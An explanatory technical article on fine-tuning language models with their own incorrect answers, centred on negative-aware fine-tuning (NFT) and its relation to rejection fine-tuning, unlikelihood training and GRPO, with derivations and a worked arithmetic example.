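# Learning from a language model's own wrong answers without reward models or preference labels

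## What a wrong answer can teach, and what counts as outside feedback

Developers can train a large language model further on answers it generated itself. This is practical in mathematics and programming because a computer can often check whether a final answer is right. The simplest methods train the model to imitate the right answers and discard the wrong ones. Other methods use the wrong answers too. Many of these depend on a reward model, a separate neural network that scores answers, or on preference labels, which are people's choices of the better of two answers. Some need neither, including negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), a 2025 method that represents wrong answers with a distribution derived from the model being trained.

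### One question, four answers

Roger has five tennis balls and buys two cans with three balls in each. How many does he have now? Liu, Song and colleagues (2024), in *Extensive Self-Contrast Enables Feedback-Free Language Model Alignment*, use this question to make a point about variety: good answers all arrive at 11, while bad ones can go wrong anywhere. Suppose a model answers it four times:

- 2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 11.
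- 5 + 3 = 8, and 8 + 3 = 11.
- 5 + 2 = 7.
- 2 × 3 = 6, and 5 + 6 = 12.

An answer checker, which the papers call a verifier, is a program that compares an answer's final number with a stored reference answer, here 11. It accepts the two answers that end in 11 and rejects the ones that end in 7 and 12. The result applies to each answer as a whole, so it doesn't show that the answer ending in 12 went wrong only at its last number, or that the one ending in 7 added cans to balls.

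Rejection fine-tuning (RFT) trains a model only on the accepted answers. Yuan, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Relationship on Learning Mathematical Reasoning with Large Language Models*, applied it to GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems. They first fine-tuned a model on the solutions that come with the dataset, then sampled 100 answers from it for every training question. They dropped each answer with a wrong result or a faulty calculation and kept one answer per distinct list of equations. They then added these answers to the original solutions and fine-tuned the pretrained model on the whole set. This filter would keep both correct answers about Roger, since their equations differ. Accuracy rose from 35.9% to 41.7% for LLaMA-7B and from 43.0% to 49.1% for LLaMA-13B, but did not improve for LLaMA-33B.

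The 7B model produced about 53 correct answers per question, so the filter removed roughly 47 of every 100 answers and the model learned nothing from them. The 33B model produced almost 89 correct answers per question, but these contained fewer than three distinct lists of equations on average, compared with more than five for the 7B model. Yuan and colleagues attribute the missing gain to this lack of variety. RFT therefore adds little new training data on questions that a model nearly always solves, and it has hardly any correct answers to train on when the model nearly always fails.

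### The basic quantities

A policy is the language model seen as a probability distribution over answers. For a question $q$ and an answer $a$ with tokens $a_1, \dots, a_n$, it is a product of next-token probabilities:

$$\pi(a \mid q) = \prod_{t=1}^{n} \pi(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

Training usually involves two versions of the model. The old policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generates a batch of answers, and the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ starts as a copy of it and changes with every update. The likelihood ratio $R = \pi_\theta / \pi_{\text{old}}$ measures how much the probability of a given token or answer has changed between the two. The success rate $r_q$ is the share of the old policy's answers to $q$ that are correct, which is 0.5 in Roger's case.

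Maximum-likelihood training adjusts the parameters $\theta$ so that a given set of answers becomes as probable as possible. It minimises $-\sum \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$, and RFT is the case in which the sum runs over accepted answers only. Reinforcement learning starts instead from a numerical reward $r(q,a)$ and tries to raise its expected value. The policy gradient gives the direction in which to move the parameters:

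$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi_\theta}\left[\, r(q,a)\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q) \,\right]$$

Each sampled answer becomes more probable in proportion to its reward. If right answers earn 1 and wrong answers earn 0, the wrong ones contribute nothing to the update, and the update on a fresh batch is the same kind that RFT makes. Wrong answers directly affect the update only if their reward is negative.

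GRPO, a reinforcement learning method from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), brings this about by comparing answers to the same question. It samples a group of $K$ answers and scores each one by its distance from the group's average, in standard deviations:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_K)}$$

If two of four answers are right, each right answer scores +1 and each wrong one −1. If only one is right, it scores about +1.73 and each wrong one about −0.58, so a rare success weighs more than a common failure. A group that is all right or all wrong gives no signal.

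The original version of GRPO took its rewards from a reward model. *DeepSeekMath* found that, on a 1.3-billion-parameter model, GRPO beat a form of RFT that samples from the current model throughout training. This is weak evidence that wrong answers are useful, because GRPO differed from RFT both in penalising bad answers and in using the reward model's finer scores. Later work, including the NFT experiments, runs GRPO with rewards of one or zero from a checker.

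A preference pair consists of two answers to one question and a label marking the better one. DPO (direct preference optimization) trains a model on such pairs without a separate reward model. The label can come from a person or from a checker, which can, for example, pair an answer ending in 11 with one ending in 12.

Pass@k is the chance that at least one of $k$ sampled answers is correct. For independent samples on one question it equals $1 - (1 - r_q)^k$, so a model that solves a problem one time in ten has a pass@1 of 10% and a pass@8 of about 57%. Training does not always improve pass@1 and pass@k together. *DeepSeekMath* reported that reinforcement learning improved majority-vote accuracy over many samples but left pass@k unchanged, and concluded that training had made existing correct answers more frequent without adding fundamental ability.

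Entropy measures how spread out the model's predictions are. For the next token it is $-\sum_v \pi(v) \log \pi(v)$, with the sum over the whole vocabulary. A model with low entropy gives much the same answer each time, which makes it harder for any method to learn from the model's own samples.

### Why reversing the imitation loss fails

Minimising $-\log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$ trains a model to give the answer $a$. Flipping the sign penalises that answer instead, but the resulting loss has no lower bound. As the probability of a wrong answer such as "7" approaches zero, the loss keeps falling, long after the model has in practice stopped giving that answer. The push against the answer does not weaken either. A model computes a token's probability $p$ from a raw score called a logit, and the derivative of $\log p$ with respect to that logit is $1 - p$, so at $p = 0.001$ the push is at 99.9%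 of its maximum.

Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Negative Preference Optimization*, saw the consequence in machine unlearning, which aims to make a model forget part of its training data. They applied the reversed loss by itself to a model that had memorised the biographies of invented authors. The model's general performance quickly dropped to zero and it began to produce gibberish, which they call catastrophic collapse. Their case is extreme because no loss on good text counteracted the reversed loss.

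Adding right answers does not remove the danger. In *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE*, Le Roux, Bellemare and colleagues (2025) analysed training on a stored batch with rewards of +1 and −1, which trains the model to imitate the right answers and avoid the wrong ones. This objective is unbounded, because pushing the probability of a single wrong answer towards zero sends it to infinity. When Llama 3 8B was trained this way on GSM8K, its test accuracy fell substantially as it moved away from the policy that had generated the data. Fresh samples avoid the problem because an answer that has become improbable is rarely sampled again, whereas training on a stored batch keeps lowering its probability.

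Deleting the wrong answers makes the objective bounded again, but Le Roux and colleagues point out that it wastes the computation spent generating them and may leave few right answers to train on for hard problems. Their method instead multiplies the push against each wrong answer by its likelihood ratio, capped at 1, so the push shrinks as the answer becomes less likely. It outperformed both the naive update and DPO in their GSM8K comparison.

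Wrong answers also share most of their words with right ones. The answer about Roger that ends in 12 matches the first correct answer up to the final number, so a reversed loss on it lowers the probability of "2 × 3 = 6" as well as that of "12". GRPO offsets some of this damage, because the correct answers in the group raise the probability of the shared steps. Deng, Ren and colleagues (2025), in *On the Effect of Negative Gradient in Group Relative Deep Reinforcement Optimization*, measured the remaining damage. For each maths question they sampled eight answers, made a single GRPO update from the same starting weights and recorded the change in the log-probability of the correct answers. On some questions it barely rose, and on some it fell. When they set all negative scores to zero, the rise was several times larger for many questions. The wrong answers behind the smallest rises were nearly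 correct or had the right result in the wrong format.

*On Group Relative Policy Optimization Collapse in Agent Search* (2025) describes the same thing in models that learn to use a search tool. In one case, a right and a wrong attempt were almost identical but received sharply different updates. In another, the wrong attempt had drifted into a long stretch of improbable nonsense. Such attempts can dominate the update because GRPO gives their improbable tokens large negative weights and their length adds more penalised tokens to the sum.

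Wrong answers can still be useful in training. In the experiments of Deng and colleagues, a version of GRPO without negative scores raised the probability of sampled correct answers faster than ordinary GRPO, but its average accuracy ended up 1.3% lower. The result comes from one small model, Qwen-Math-1.5B, but it suggests that penalizing wrong answers does some good.

### Unlikelihood training

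An early attempt at a safer penalty came from Welleck, Kulikov and colleagues (2019), in *Neural Text Degeneration with Unlikelihood Training*. Their concern was repetition. When a standard model continued a text by always choosing the most probable next token, 43% of the word sequences they counted were repeats, against 0.5% in human text. For each position $t$ they defined a set $C^t$ of negative candidates, tokens that the model should avoid there, and added this loss:

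$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{UL}}^t = -\sum_{c \in C^t} \log\left(1 - p_\theta(c \mid x_{<t})\right)$$

Training also keeps the ordinary likelihood loss on the true next token, and a weight $\alpha$ sets the balance between the two losses. In the basic version, the negative candidates are the tokens that have already appeared in the passage, except the true next one. In a second version, the model writes a continuation, and every token in it that belongs to a repeated sequence becomes a negative candidate. Both versions made the output less repetitive without hurting the model's fit to ordinary text.

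The loss reaches its minimum of zero when the candidate's probability $p$ is zero. Its gradient with respect to the candidate's logit has magnitude $p$, compared with $1 - p$ for the reversed imitation loss, so training barely lowers the logit of a token that is already very unlikely.

The weakness appears as $p$ approaches 1, where the loss grows without limit and the push is strongest. *Offline Exploration-Aware Fine-Tuning for Long-Chain Mathematical Reasoning* (2026) attributes the instability to the factor $p/(1-p)$ in the gradient on the other tokens. That factor does grow without limit, but it multiplies the probabilities of those tokens, which sum to $1 - p$, so their combined push is $p$ and never exceeds 1.

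The more serious problem is that the strongest penalty falls on the tokens the model is surest of. Pei, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Negative Self-Distillation*, point out that these are often punctuation and spaces, which appear in both flawed and sound reasoning. Penalising them damages the model's command of language without improving its mathematics. Welleck and colleagues could largely avoid this because repetition can be identified token by token, whereas a checker that rejects a maths answer doesn't show which tokens were wrong.

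Unlikelihood training takes probability away from a wrong token and spreads it over the other tokens in proportion to the probability they already have. A penalty on "12" makes "11" more likely, but also "10" and "13". How much a model learns from a wrong answer therefore depends a good deal on how much probability it already gives the right one.

### What "without external feedback" means

Papers in this area describe their methods as free of teachers, feedback or labels, but these terms mean different things. Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2025) write in *NFT* that their method works with "no external teachers". No person or stronger model supplies worked solutions, and no reward model scores the answers. However, the training data, a public set called DAPO-Math-17k, pairs every question with its correct answer as a whole number. The checker depends on these answers, so somebody had to solve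 the problems first. NFT uses no outside explanation of how to reach the answer or where an attempt went wrong.

Liu and colleagues call their method, Self-Contrast, "feedback-free". It has no answer key, but it needs a demonstration for every prompt, meaning a good answer from outside the model. It also needs a pretrained embedding model, a network that turns texts into vectors so their similarity can be measured. Sampled answers that are too dissimilar to the demonstration count as wrong. On two of the three datasets, the demonstrations had won earlier preference rankings, so the method relied indirectly on human or machine judgements of quality.

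Negative Self-Distillation goes furthest in avoiding outside feedback. Pei and colleagues take the questions from a maths dataset, discard the answers and train the model away from flawed reasoning that it was prompted to produce. However, they report results from the checkpoint that did best on a validation set, and choosing it presumably required known answers.

| What comes from outside | What marks an answer, or part of it, as wrong | Example |
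|---|---|---|
| Questions with checkable answers | The final result differs from the stored one | NFT |
| Demonstrations only | The answer is unlike the demonstration | Self-Contrast |
| Questions alone | A prompt for bad reasoning makes the token more probable | Negative Self-Distillation |

The rows cannot be ranked simply by how much help they give. A demonstration holds far more information than a single number, but a program cannot easily use it to grade a new answer, and a good answer may differ from it. The checker's verdict is more reliable, but it depends on the answer key and on whether the checker can recognise a correct result in an unexpected format. With questions alone, the signal is limited by how well the model can produce relevant mistakes on request, which Pei and colleagues list as a limitation for very small or weak models.

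## Negative-aware fine-tuning: how the implicit negative policy works

Negative-aware fine-tuning (NFT), which Chen and colleagues presented at the machine learning conference ICLR in 2026, has the same target as rejection fine-tuning (RFT). Both aim for a model that answers the way the old policy does when it is right. RFT does this by imitating right answers, and NFT uses the wrong answers as well. The right and wrong answers together make up the old policy, so if the old policy and one part are known, the other part can be found by subtraction.

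### Splitting the old policy

Let $r = 1$ stand for a right answer and $r = 0$ for a wrong one. Bayes' rule gives the distribution of the old policy's answers among the right ones:

$$\pi^+(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q)\; p(r=1 \mid q, a)}{r_q}$$

The factor $p(r=1 \mid q,a)$ is the checker's verdict, which is 1 or 0. The denominator is the total probability that the old policy gives to right answers, which is the success rate $r_q$. The distribution among the wrong answers has the same form:

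$$\pi^-(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q)\,\left[1 - p(r=1 \mid q, a)\right]}{1 - r_q}$$

Multiplying each equation by its denominator and adding the two gives back the old policy:

$$r_q\, \pi^+(a \mid q) + (1 - r_q)\, \pi^-(a \mid q) = \pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q)$$

The old policy is thus a mixture of a positive part and a negative part, with weights $r_q$ and $1 - r_q$. For example, if the old policy gives only the four answers about Roger's tennis balls, with the probabilities below, its success rate is 0.2 + 0.1 = 0.3.

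| Answer | Verdict | Old policy | Positive part | Negative part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11 | right | 0.2 | 0.667 | 0 |
| 5 + 3 = 8, 8 + 3 = 11 | right | 0.1 | 0.333 | 0 |
| 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 12 | wrong | 0.4 | 0 | 0.571 |
| 5 + 2 = 7 | wrong | 0.3 | 0 | 0.429 |

The parts recombine as they should: 0.3 × 0.667 = 0.2 for the first answer and 0.7 × 0.571 = 0.4 for the third.

The positive part, $\pi^+$, is the old policy with the wrong answers deleted and every right answer scaled up by the same factor, $1/r_q$. The first answer stays twice as likely as the second, and no new answers are added. A model that matched $\pi^+$ exactly would never get this question wrong, so in theory one round of training would be enough. In practice, each round moves the model only part of the way, and the improved model then generates new answers as the next old policy. NVIDIA calls the two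 ideas "policy splitting" and "policy improvement" on its project page for NFT.

### The implicit negative policy

One way to use the mixture would be to train a second network on the wrong answers and subtract its predictions from the old policy. NFT avoids the second network by running the subtraction the other way. It puts the trained policy $\pi_\theta$ in the place of $\pi^+$ and solves for the negative part:

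$$\pi_\theta^-(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q) - r_q\, \pi_\theta(a \mid q)}{1 - r_q}$$

This is the implicit negative policy, which has no parameters of its own. The probability it gives an answer depends only on that answer's probabilities under $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and on the success rate $r_q$. NFT trains it by maximum likelihood on wrong answers, as RFT trains the ordinary policy on right ones. Since $\pi_{\text{old}}$ and $r_q$ are fixed, making a wrong answer more probable under $\pi_\theta^-$ requires making it less probable under $\pi_\theta$.

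At the start of a round, $\pi_\theta$ equals $\pi_{\text{old}}$, so the formula makes $\pi_\theta^-$ equal to $\pi_{\text{old}}$ too. Training then moves $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi_\theta^-$ apart. In the example, the implicit negative policy starts by giving the third answer a probability of 0.4. As that answer's probability under $\pi_\theta$ falls to zero, its probability under $\pi_\theta^-$ rises to a maximum of 0.4/0.7 = 0.571, the figure in the table. Because of this maximum, the loss has a lower bound, unlike the reversed imitation loss.

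The push also fades on the way down. The gradient of the loss $-\log \pi_\theta^-(a \mid q)$ is

$$\frac{r_q R}{1 - r_q R}\, \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid q)$$

where $R$ is the likelihood ratio. With $r_q = 0.3$ the factor in front is 0.43 at the start of the round, when $R = 1$. Once the answer has dropped to a tenth of its old probability, the factor is 0.03. Le Roux and colleagues get a similar fading by multiplying the penalty by the likelihood ratio directly. In NFT it comes out of the maximum-likelihood objective.

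### Recovering the right answers from the wrong ones

Chen and colleagues prove that, in principle, wrong answers are enough. Suppose that $0 < r_q < 1$ for every question and that data and model capacity are unlimited. Then the policy that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_{a \sim \pi^-}\left[\log \pi_\theta^-(a \mid q)\right]$$

is $\pi_\theta = \pi^+$, for every question and every answer.

The proof starts by subtracting the constant $\mathbb{E}[\log \pi^-(a \mid q)]$ from the objective, which gives the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between $\pi^-$ and $\pi_\theta^-$, a measure of how far one distribution is from another. This divergence is zero when the two distributions are equal and positive otherwise, so the best fit has $\pi_\theta^- = \pi^-$. The same formula links $\pi_\theta^-$ to $\pi_\theta$ and $\pi^-$ to $\pi^+$, so $\pi_\theta = \pi^+$ as well.

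The assumption of unlimited data means that training includes every wrong answer in its true proportion, and the assumption of unlimited capacity means that the model can fit every question without disturbing its fit to the others. The condition on $r_q$ is needed because the formula divides by zero when $r_q = 1$. When $r_q = 0$, the trained policy no longer appears in it.

The proof's divergence argument also requires proper probability distributions, a condition that the theorem doesn't state. The implicit negative policy always sums to 1, but it is negative for any answer whose probability under $\pi_\theta$ exceeds $\pi_{\text{old}}/r_q$. For example, a trained policy that always gives the first answer about Roger assigns zero probability to both wrong answers. $\pi_\theta^-$ then takes the ideal values 0.571 and 0.429 on them, and the loss on wrong answers is as low as it can get. Yet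 this policy is not $\pi^+$, because it never gives the second right answer. $\pi_\theta^-$ is (0.2 − 0.3)/0.7 = −0.14 on the first answer, but the loss on wrong answers doesn't include this value.

The theorem holds if $\pi_\theta^-$ has to be non-negative everywhere. The first answer's probability can then be at most 0.2/0.3 = 0.667, and the second's at most 0.1/0.3 = 0.333. With no probability on the wrong answers, these two must sum to 1, so each must equal its limit.

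Gradient descent doesn't enforce this condition. In a toy model with one adjustable score per answer, training only on wrong answers in small steps raises the probability of the likelier right answer faster than that of the other, and would eventually give it all the probability if training continued indefinitely. NFT avoids this because it also trains on right answers, and the imitation loss is lowest when their probabilities stay in a two-to-one ratio.

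### One update on one wrong answer

The toy model also shows how training on a wrong answer can raise the probability of right answers that aren't in the batch. Suppose the model turns its four scores into probabilities with the softmax function, which exponentiates each score and divides it by the sum of the exponentials. The model samples only the third answer, the one ending in 12, and takes one gradient step of size 1. The third answer's score falls by 0.43 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.26. Each other answer's score rises by 0.43 times that answer's probability.

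| Answer | Before | After one step | Target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 11 (right) | 0.200 | 0.224 | 0.667 |
| 5 + 3 = 8, 8 + 3 = 11 (right) | 0.100 | 0.107 | 0.333 |
| 2 × 3 = 6, 5 + 6 = 12 (wrong) | 0.400 | 0.318 | 0 |
| 5 + 2 = 7 (wrong) | 0.300 | 0.351 | 0 |

Both right answers gain probability although training included neither. The other wrong answer gains more than either because it started more probable. Training lowers its probability only if the model samples it too. Xu, He and colleagues (2026), in *Negative-Only Policy Optimization for One-Sided Verifiable Rewards*, make this a general objection to learning from failures: rejected answers show what to avoid, but not where the probability should go. The theorem avoids the objection by assuming that training includes all the wrong answers.

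Averaged over everything the old policy might produce, the first-step updates from wrong answers raise both right answers and lower both wrong ones. Their average points in exactly the same direction as the average update from right answers and is $r_q/(1-r_q)$ times as large, or 43% in the example. This is because the old policy is a mixture of a right-answer part and a wrong-answer part, so a push towards one is a push away from the other.

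With unlimited samples, the wrong answers would add no new direction to the first step. They help because real batches are small. If a model samples 16 answers at a success rate of 0.3, about 5 are right and 11 are wrong. RFT estimates the direction from only the 5 right answers, while NFT also has a second estimate from the 11 wrong ones.

A real language model doesn't have a separate score for each answer, so penalizing a wrong answer also lowers the probability of the steps it shares with right answers. NFT, like GRPO, depends on the right answers in the batch to raise that probability again.

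### The loss used in practice

Combining the two kinds of answers gives a loss for one answer $a$ with verdict $r$. Chen and colleagues write it in terms of the whole answer's likelihood ratio $R$:

$$\mathcal{L} = r\left[-\log R\right] + (1 - r)\left[-\log \frac{1 - r_q R}{1 - r_q}\right]$$

Dividing by the old policy's probability shifts the loss by a constant, so the gradient does not change. The loss is zero at the start of every round, when $R = 1$.

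This version treats each answer as a single unit, which works badly for long answers. An answer's probability is a product over its tokens, so small changes multiply. If each of 500 tokens becomes 1% more probable, $R$ for the whole answer is about 145. With $r_q = 0.3$, the expression inside the logarithm is then far below zero and the loss is undefined. Chen and colleagues therefore give each token its own ratio $R^t$ and add up the losses:

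$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{NFT}} = -\sum_{q,a,r} \omega(q) \sum_t \left[ r \log R^t + (1-r) \log \max\nolimits_v\!\left( \frac{1 - \hat r_q R^t}{1 - \hat r_q},\; \epsilon \right) \right]$$

Here $\hat r_q$ is the share of right answers in the sample, $\omega(q)$ is a weight for the question, and $\epsilon$ is a floor on the negative ratio, the fraction inside the second logarithm.

The negative ratio needs a floor because a single token can still make its logarithm undefined. Suppose a model solves a question three times in four, and a token from one of its wrong answers rises in probability from 0.6 to 0.8. The ratio $R^t$ is then $4/3$, and the numerator of the negative ratio, $1 - 0.75 \times 4/3$, is zero. Even before that point the penalty becomes large. At a probability of 0.75, the negative ratio is 0.25, and its reciprocal, which multiplies the gradient, is 4. The floor keeps the negative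 ratio from falling below $\epsilon$, so the multiplier cannot exceed $1/\epsilon$.

An ordinary maximum would be constant below the floor, so its gradient would be zero and training would stop lowering the probability of wrong tokens that had become more likely. The subscript in $\max_v$ marks a "straight-through" version, which uses the floored value to compute the loss but passes the gradient back as if there were no floor. This limits the size of the gradient without changing its direction.

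Chen and colleagues set the floor $\epsilon$ to 1 by default, after finding that values near zero hurt performance. At this setting the floor applies often, because the negative ratio is below 1 whenever a wrong token is more likely than it was under the old policy. All such tokens get a multiplier of 1. Tokens that have become less likely have a negative ratio above 1, so they get a smaller multiplier.

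The default question weight is $\omega(q) = 1 - \hat r_q$, which gives hard questions more influence. At the first step of a round, each right answer is pushed up with weight $1 - \hat r_q$ and each wrong one is pushed down with weight $\hat r_q$, so the total upward and downward weights are equal. If one answer in 16 is right, it gets 0.94 and the 15 wrong ones get 0.06 each. If 15 are right, they get 0.06 each and the wrong one gets 0.94. A variant of GRPO uses the same weights, and setting $\omega(q) = \sqrt{(1-\hat r_q)/\hat r_q}$ instead reproduces the first step of the original GRPO.

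A rare mistake therefore counts for much more than a common one. When nearly all of the old policy's answers are wrong, the negative part of the mixture is almost the whole policy, so one more wrong answer provides little information about the positive part.

The sample share $\hat r_q$ is an estimate. With 16 answers and a true rate of 0.3, the number of right ones typically varies by about two in either direction, so $\hat r_q$ could easily be 0.19 or 0.44. Before applying the question weight, the first-step penalty on a wrong answer would then be 0.23 or 0.78 instead of 0.43. An error in the estimate changes how strongly training pushes against wrong answers, but it never makes training push toward them.

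NFT drops every question on which the sampled answers are all right or all wrong. If all are wrong, $\hat r_q = 0$ and the implicit negative policy equals the old policy whatever the parameters are, so the question provides no gradient. If all are right, $\hat r_q = 1$ and the formula for that policy divides by zero.

This filter removes many hard questions. A model that solves a question one time in 20 has a 44% chance of getting all 16 answers wrong. For a question it solves one time in 100, the chance is 85%. *Don't Waste Mistakes* (2025) proposes keeping groups with only wrong answers. It adjusts each answer's reward according to the old policy's confidence in that answer, so the wrong answers in a group get different rewards and the group produces a gradient.

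Xu and colleagues deliberately drop groups in which every answer failed, because such groups give no sign of where the probability could usefully go. Their method trains only on rejected answers and by default weights each one by the share of its group that passed the check, which is zero when every answer failed. Under its default settings, NFT gives a wrong answer the same weight at the first step, although the two teams reached it by different arguments.

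The case for dropping these groups is fairly strong in NFT. If the true success rate is 0.05, the correct weight on each wrong answer is only 0.05, so dropping the group loses little signal. The wasted computation is a bigger drawback. In the NFT experiments, GRPO ran without the filter and completed over 580 rounds of sampling and training in roughly the time the filtered methods took to complete 320.

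Negative-aware fine-tuning needs only one copy of the model in memory. Its loss uses the old policy's probabilities only for tokens that the old policy generated, so the program can store those probabilities while generating the answers. A learned negative policy would require a second copy.

### The algorithm

A round of NFT in the main experiments runs as follows:

1. The current model becomes the old policy and writes 16 answers to each of 512 questions. The checker marks every answer. An answer cut off at the length limit counts as wrong, which discourages rambling.
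2. The program computes $\hat r_q$ for each question and stores it with the answers, their marks and the old policy's probability for every token. It filters out questions with only right or only wrong answers.
3. The program splits the data into 16 mini-batches. For each one, the model recomputes the probability of every token, which gives the ratios $R^t$. For tokens in wrong answers, the program converts $R^t$ into the negative ratio and applies the floor. It then takes one gradient step that raises the weighted sum of the logarithms.
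4. After 16 steps, the updated model becomes the old policy for the next round.

Chen and colleagues ran 320 rounds, or just over 5,000 gradient steps. In the first mini-batch of a round, every ratio is exactly 1, so the loss is zero but its gradient is not. By the last mini-batch, the model has been updated 15 times since it wrote the answers. The floor and the fading penalty only take effect after the first mini-batch.

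### One success rate for every token

Moving from whole answers to tokens involves an approximation. The mixture holds for tokens as well, but with a different weight. Let $V_t$ be the probability that the old policy ends up with a right answer, given the question and the text it has written so far. Then

$$\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) = V_t\, \pi^+(a_t \mid q, a_{<t}) + (1 - V_t)\, \pi^-(a_t \mid q, a_{<t})$$

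*OPPO* (Li, Miao and colleagues, 2026) uses this identity to work out how much credit to assign each token, and *TPPO* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) proves an equivalent one. $V_t$ equals $r_q$ before the first token and then changes with every token, but NFT uses $\hat r_q$ throughout. Li, Miao and colleagues point out that GRPO makes the same simplification.

In Roger's case the differences are large. Here each calculation counts as a single step. The old policy writes "2 × 3 = 6" and then reaches 11 with probability 0.2, or writes it and then reaches 12 with probability 0.4, so the chance of success after that step is one third. The chance of success is 1 after "5 + 3 = 8" and 0 after "5 + 2". NFT uses 0.3 for all three.

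Measurements on real models show similar jumps. Wang and colleagues estimated $V_t$ at several points in an answer by sampling up to 128 continuations from each. In one trigonometry problem, the chance of success fell by 0.992 when the model wrongly claimed that $x = 0$ was the only solution, while in another problem a correct step raised it by 0.430. *Cliff Tokens* (2026) looks for sharp drops between neighbouring tokens by sampling 64 continuations from each position. In answers that had gone wrong, removing the token at the drop could restore the model's performance.

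*The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) shows mathematically that the chance of success rises on average along right answers, and by the same logic it falls on average along wrong ones. In the Roger example, the chance starts at 0.3, and after one step it averages 0.56 among right answers and 0.19 among wrong ones. NFT's single rate is therefore usually too high in the later parts of a wrong answer, where the outcome is often already settled.

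As a result, NFT penalises some tokens too much and others too little. Once a model has written "5 + 2", it can no longer reach the correct answer, so the exact weight is zero and no later token should be penalised. NFT still penalises the "7" that follows, although the arithmetic is correct. It also penalises decisive errors too lightly. If a token lowers the chance of success by 0.992, that chance was at least 0.992 beforehand, so the exact first-step penalty, $V_t/(1 - V_t)$, would be at least 124. NFT's penalty is 0.43 for a question with a success rate of 0.3. A penalty of 124 would hardly be usable without a cap, but the comparison shows how evenly NFT spreads penalties across tokens.

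Much of the misplaced penalty cancels out over many samples. Suppose that after "5 + 2 =" the model writes 7 in 95% of cases and 8 in the rest, and the final answer is always wrong. NFT then penalises both tokens. It penalises 7 more often, but each penalty is weaker because the push on a token shrinks as its probability nears 1. At the first training step, the effects of the two penalties balance exactly. In a small batch they don't fully cancel and leave noise, a problem Li and colleagues also point out in GRPO.

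At the first step, every ratio is 1, so the token-level loss has exactly the same gradient as the whole-answer loss, for which $r_q$ is the correct weight. The approximation matters from the second mini-batch onwards, and it also changes the token probabilities that training moves towards. Suppose the model is choosing between two equally likely tokens, with a 0.9 chance of success after one and 0.5 after the other. The positive part gives the better token a probability of 0.64. If the success rate for the whole question is 0.3, the NFT loss without its floor is lowest at about 0.68. The theorem therefore doesn't hold exactly for the loss that Chen and colleagues trained with, though the error in this case is modest.

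Sampling 128 continuations at many points in every answer gives better estimates of $V_t$, but takes far too much computation for routine training. PPO, an older reinforcement learning method, trains a separate network to predict $V_t$. Wang and colleagues found that such a network predicted whether the value was rising or falling between two points in an answer no better than chance, with accuracy going from 50.3% to 45.9% during training. Their improved network reached only 52.7% in a controlled comparison, against 50.7% for a standard one trained with the same loss, yet language models trained with the improved network scored 7.0 and 8.4 points higher in mathematics than with ordinary PPO.

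Li and colleagues avoid a value network by running the model over each answer a second time with the reference answer added to the prompt. They treat the change in each token's probability as evidence of whether the answer is heading toward a correct result. This estimate becomes less accurate as answers get longer. Their method outperformed GRPO and two other methods by up to 6.0 points on AMC'23, a set of competition problems. Both teams used reinforcement learning losses, so their gains don't measure how much NFT's performance suffers from using a single rate, but they suggest that the effect is not negligible.

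### Graded rewards

NFT also works when the checker gives partial credit. A reward between 0 and 1 then stands for the probability that an answer counts as right. An answer with a reward of 0.7 enters the loss twice, as a right answer with weight 0.7 and as a wrong one with weight 0.3. The success rate becomes the average reward, and the positive part becomes the old policy reweighted by reward:

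$$\pi^+(a \mid q) = \frac{\pi_{\text{old}}(a \mid q)\; r(q,a)}{r_q}$$

Chen and colleagues prove that this is again the optimum by showing that the gradient is zero there. This can be checked directly for rewards strictly between 0 and 1. At exactly 1, their expression becomes zero divided by zero, so the case where answers are graded only as right or wrong still needs the earlier argument.

Partial credit makes the target less drastic. If the answer ending in 12 earned half credit for its correct first calculation, the average reward would be 0.5 and the four target probabilities would be 0.4, 0.2, 0.4 and 0. The half-right answer keeps its old probability of 0.4 because its reward is exactly average. If the model reached that target and began a new round, the average reward would rise to 0.8 and the answer's next target would fall to 0.25. Partial credit therefore removes a flawed answer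 over several rounds, as better answers raise the average. The main NFT experiments did not use partial credit. Chen and colleagues removed a graded penalty for overlong answers from the code they built on, so that every reward was 0 or 1.

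## How NFT compares with imitation, DPO and reinforcement learning

Chen and colleagues prove that NFT and GRPO make the same update on freshly sampled answers when rewards are 0 or 1, although NFT is derived from maximum likelihood and GRPO from the policy gradient. They also compared NFT with a version of DPO, rejection fine-tuning (RFT) and several reinforcement learning methods. NFT scored higher than RFT and about as high as the best reinforcement learning method, but RFT alone achieved roughly 80% of the improvement.

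### The same update on fresh answers

Suppose the old policy answers a question 16 times and gets 4 right, so that $\hat r_q = 0.25$. As in the earlier case of one right answer in four, GRPO scores each right answer +1.73 and each wrong one −0.58. For any success rate between 0 and 1, the two scores are

$$A^+ = \sqrt{\frac{1-\hat r_q}{\hat r_q}}, \qquad A^- = -\sqrt{\frac{\hat r_q}{1-\hat r_q}}$$

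NFT raises the probability of each token in a right answer with the question weight $\omega(q)$. When the likelihood ratio $R$ is 1, it lowers the probability of each token in a wrong answer with weight $\omega(q)\,\hat r_q/(1-\hat r_q)$. If $\omega(q) = \sqrt{(1-\hat r_q)/\hat r_q}$ and $\hat r_q = 0.25$, these weights are 1.73 for right tokens and 1.73 × 0.25/0.75 = 0.58 for wrong ones. With this choice of $\omega(q)$, both methods give every token the same weight, so their gradients are identical. The only other condition is that the floor $\epsilon$ is at most 1.

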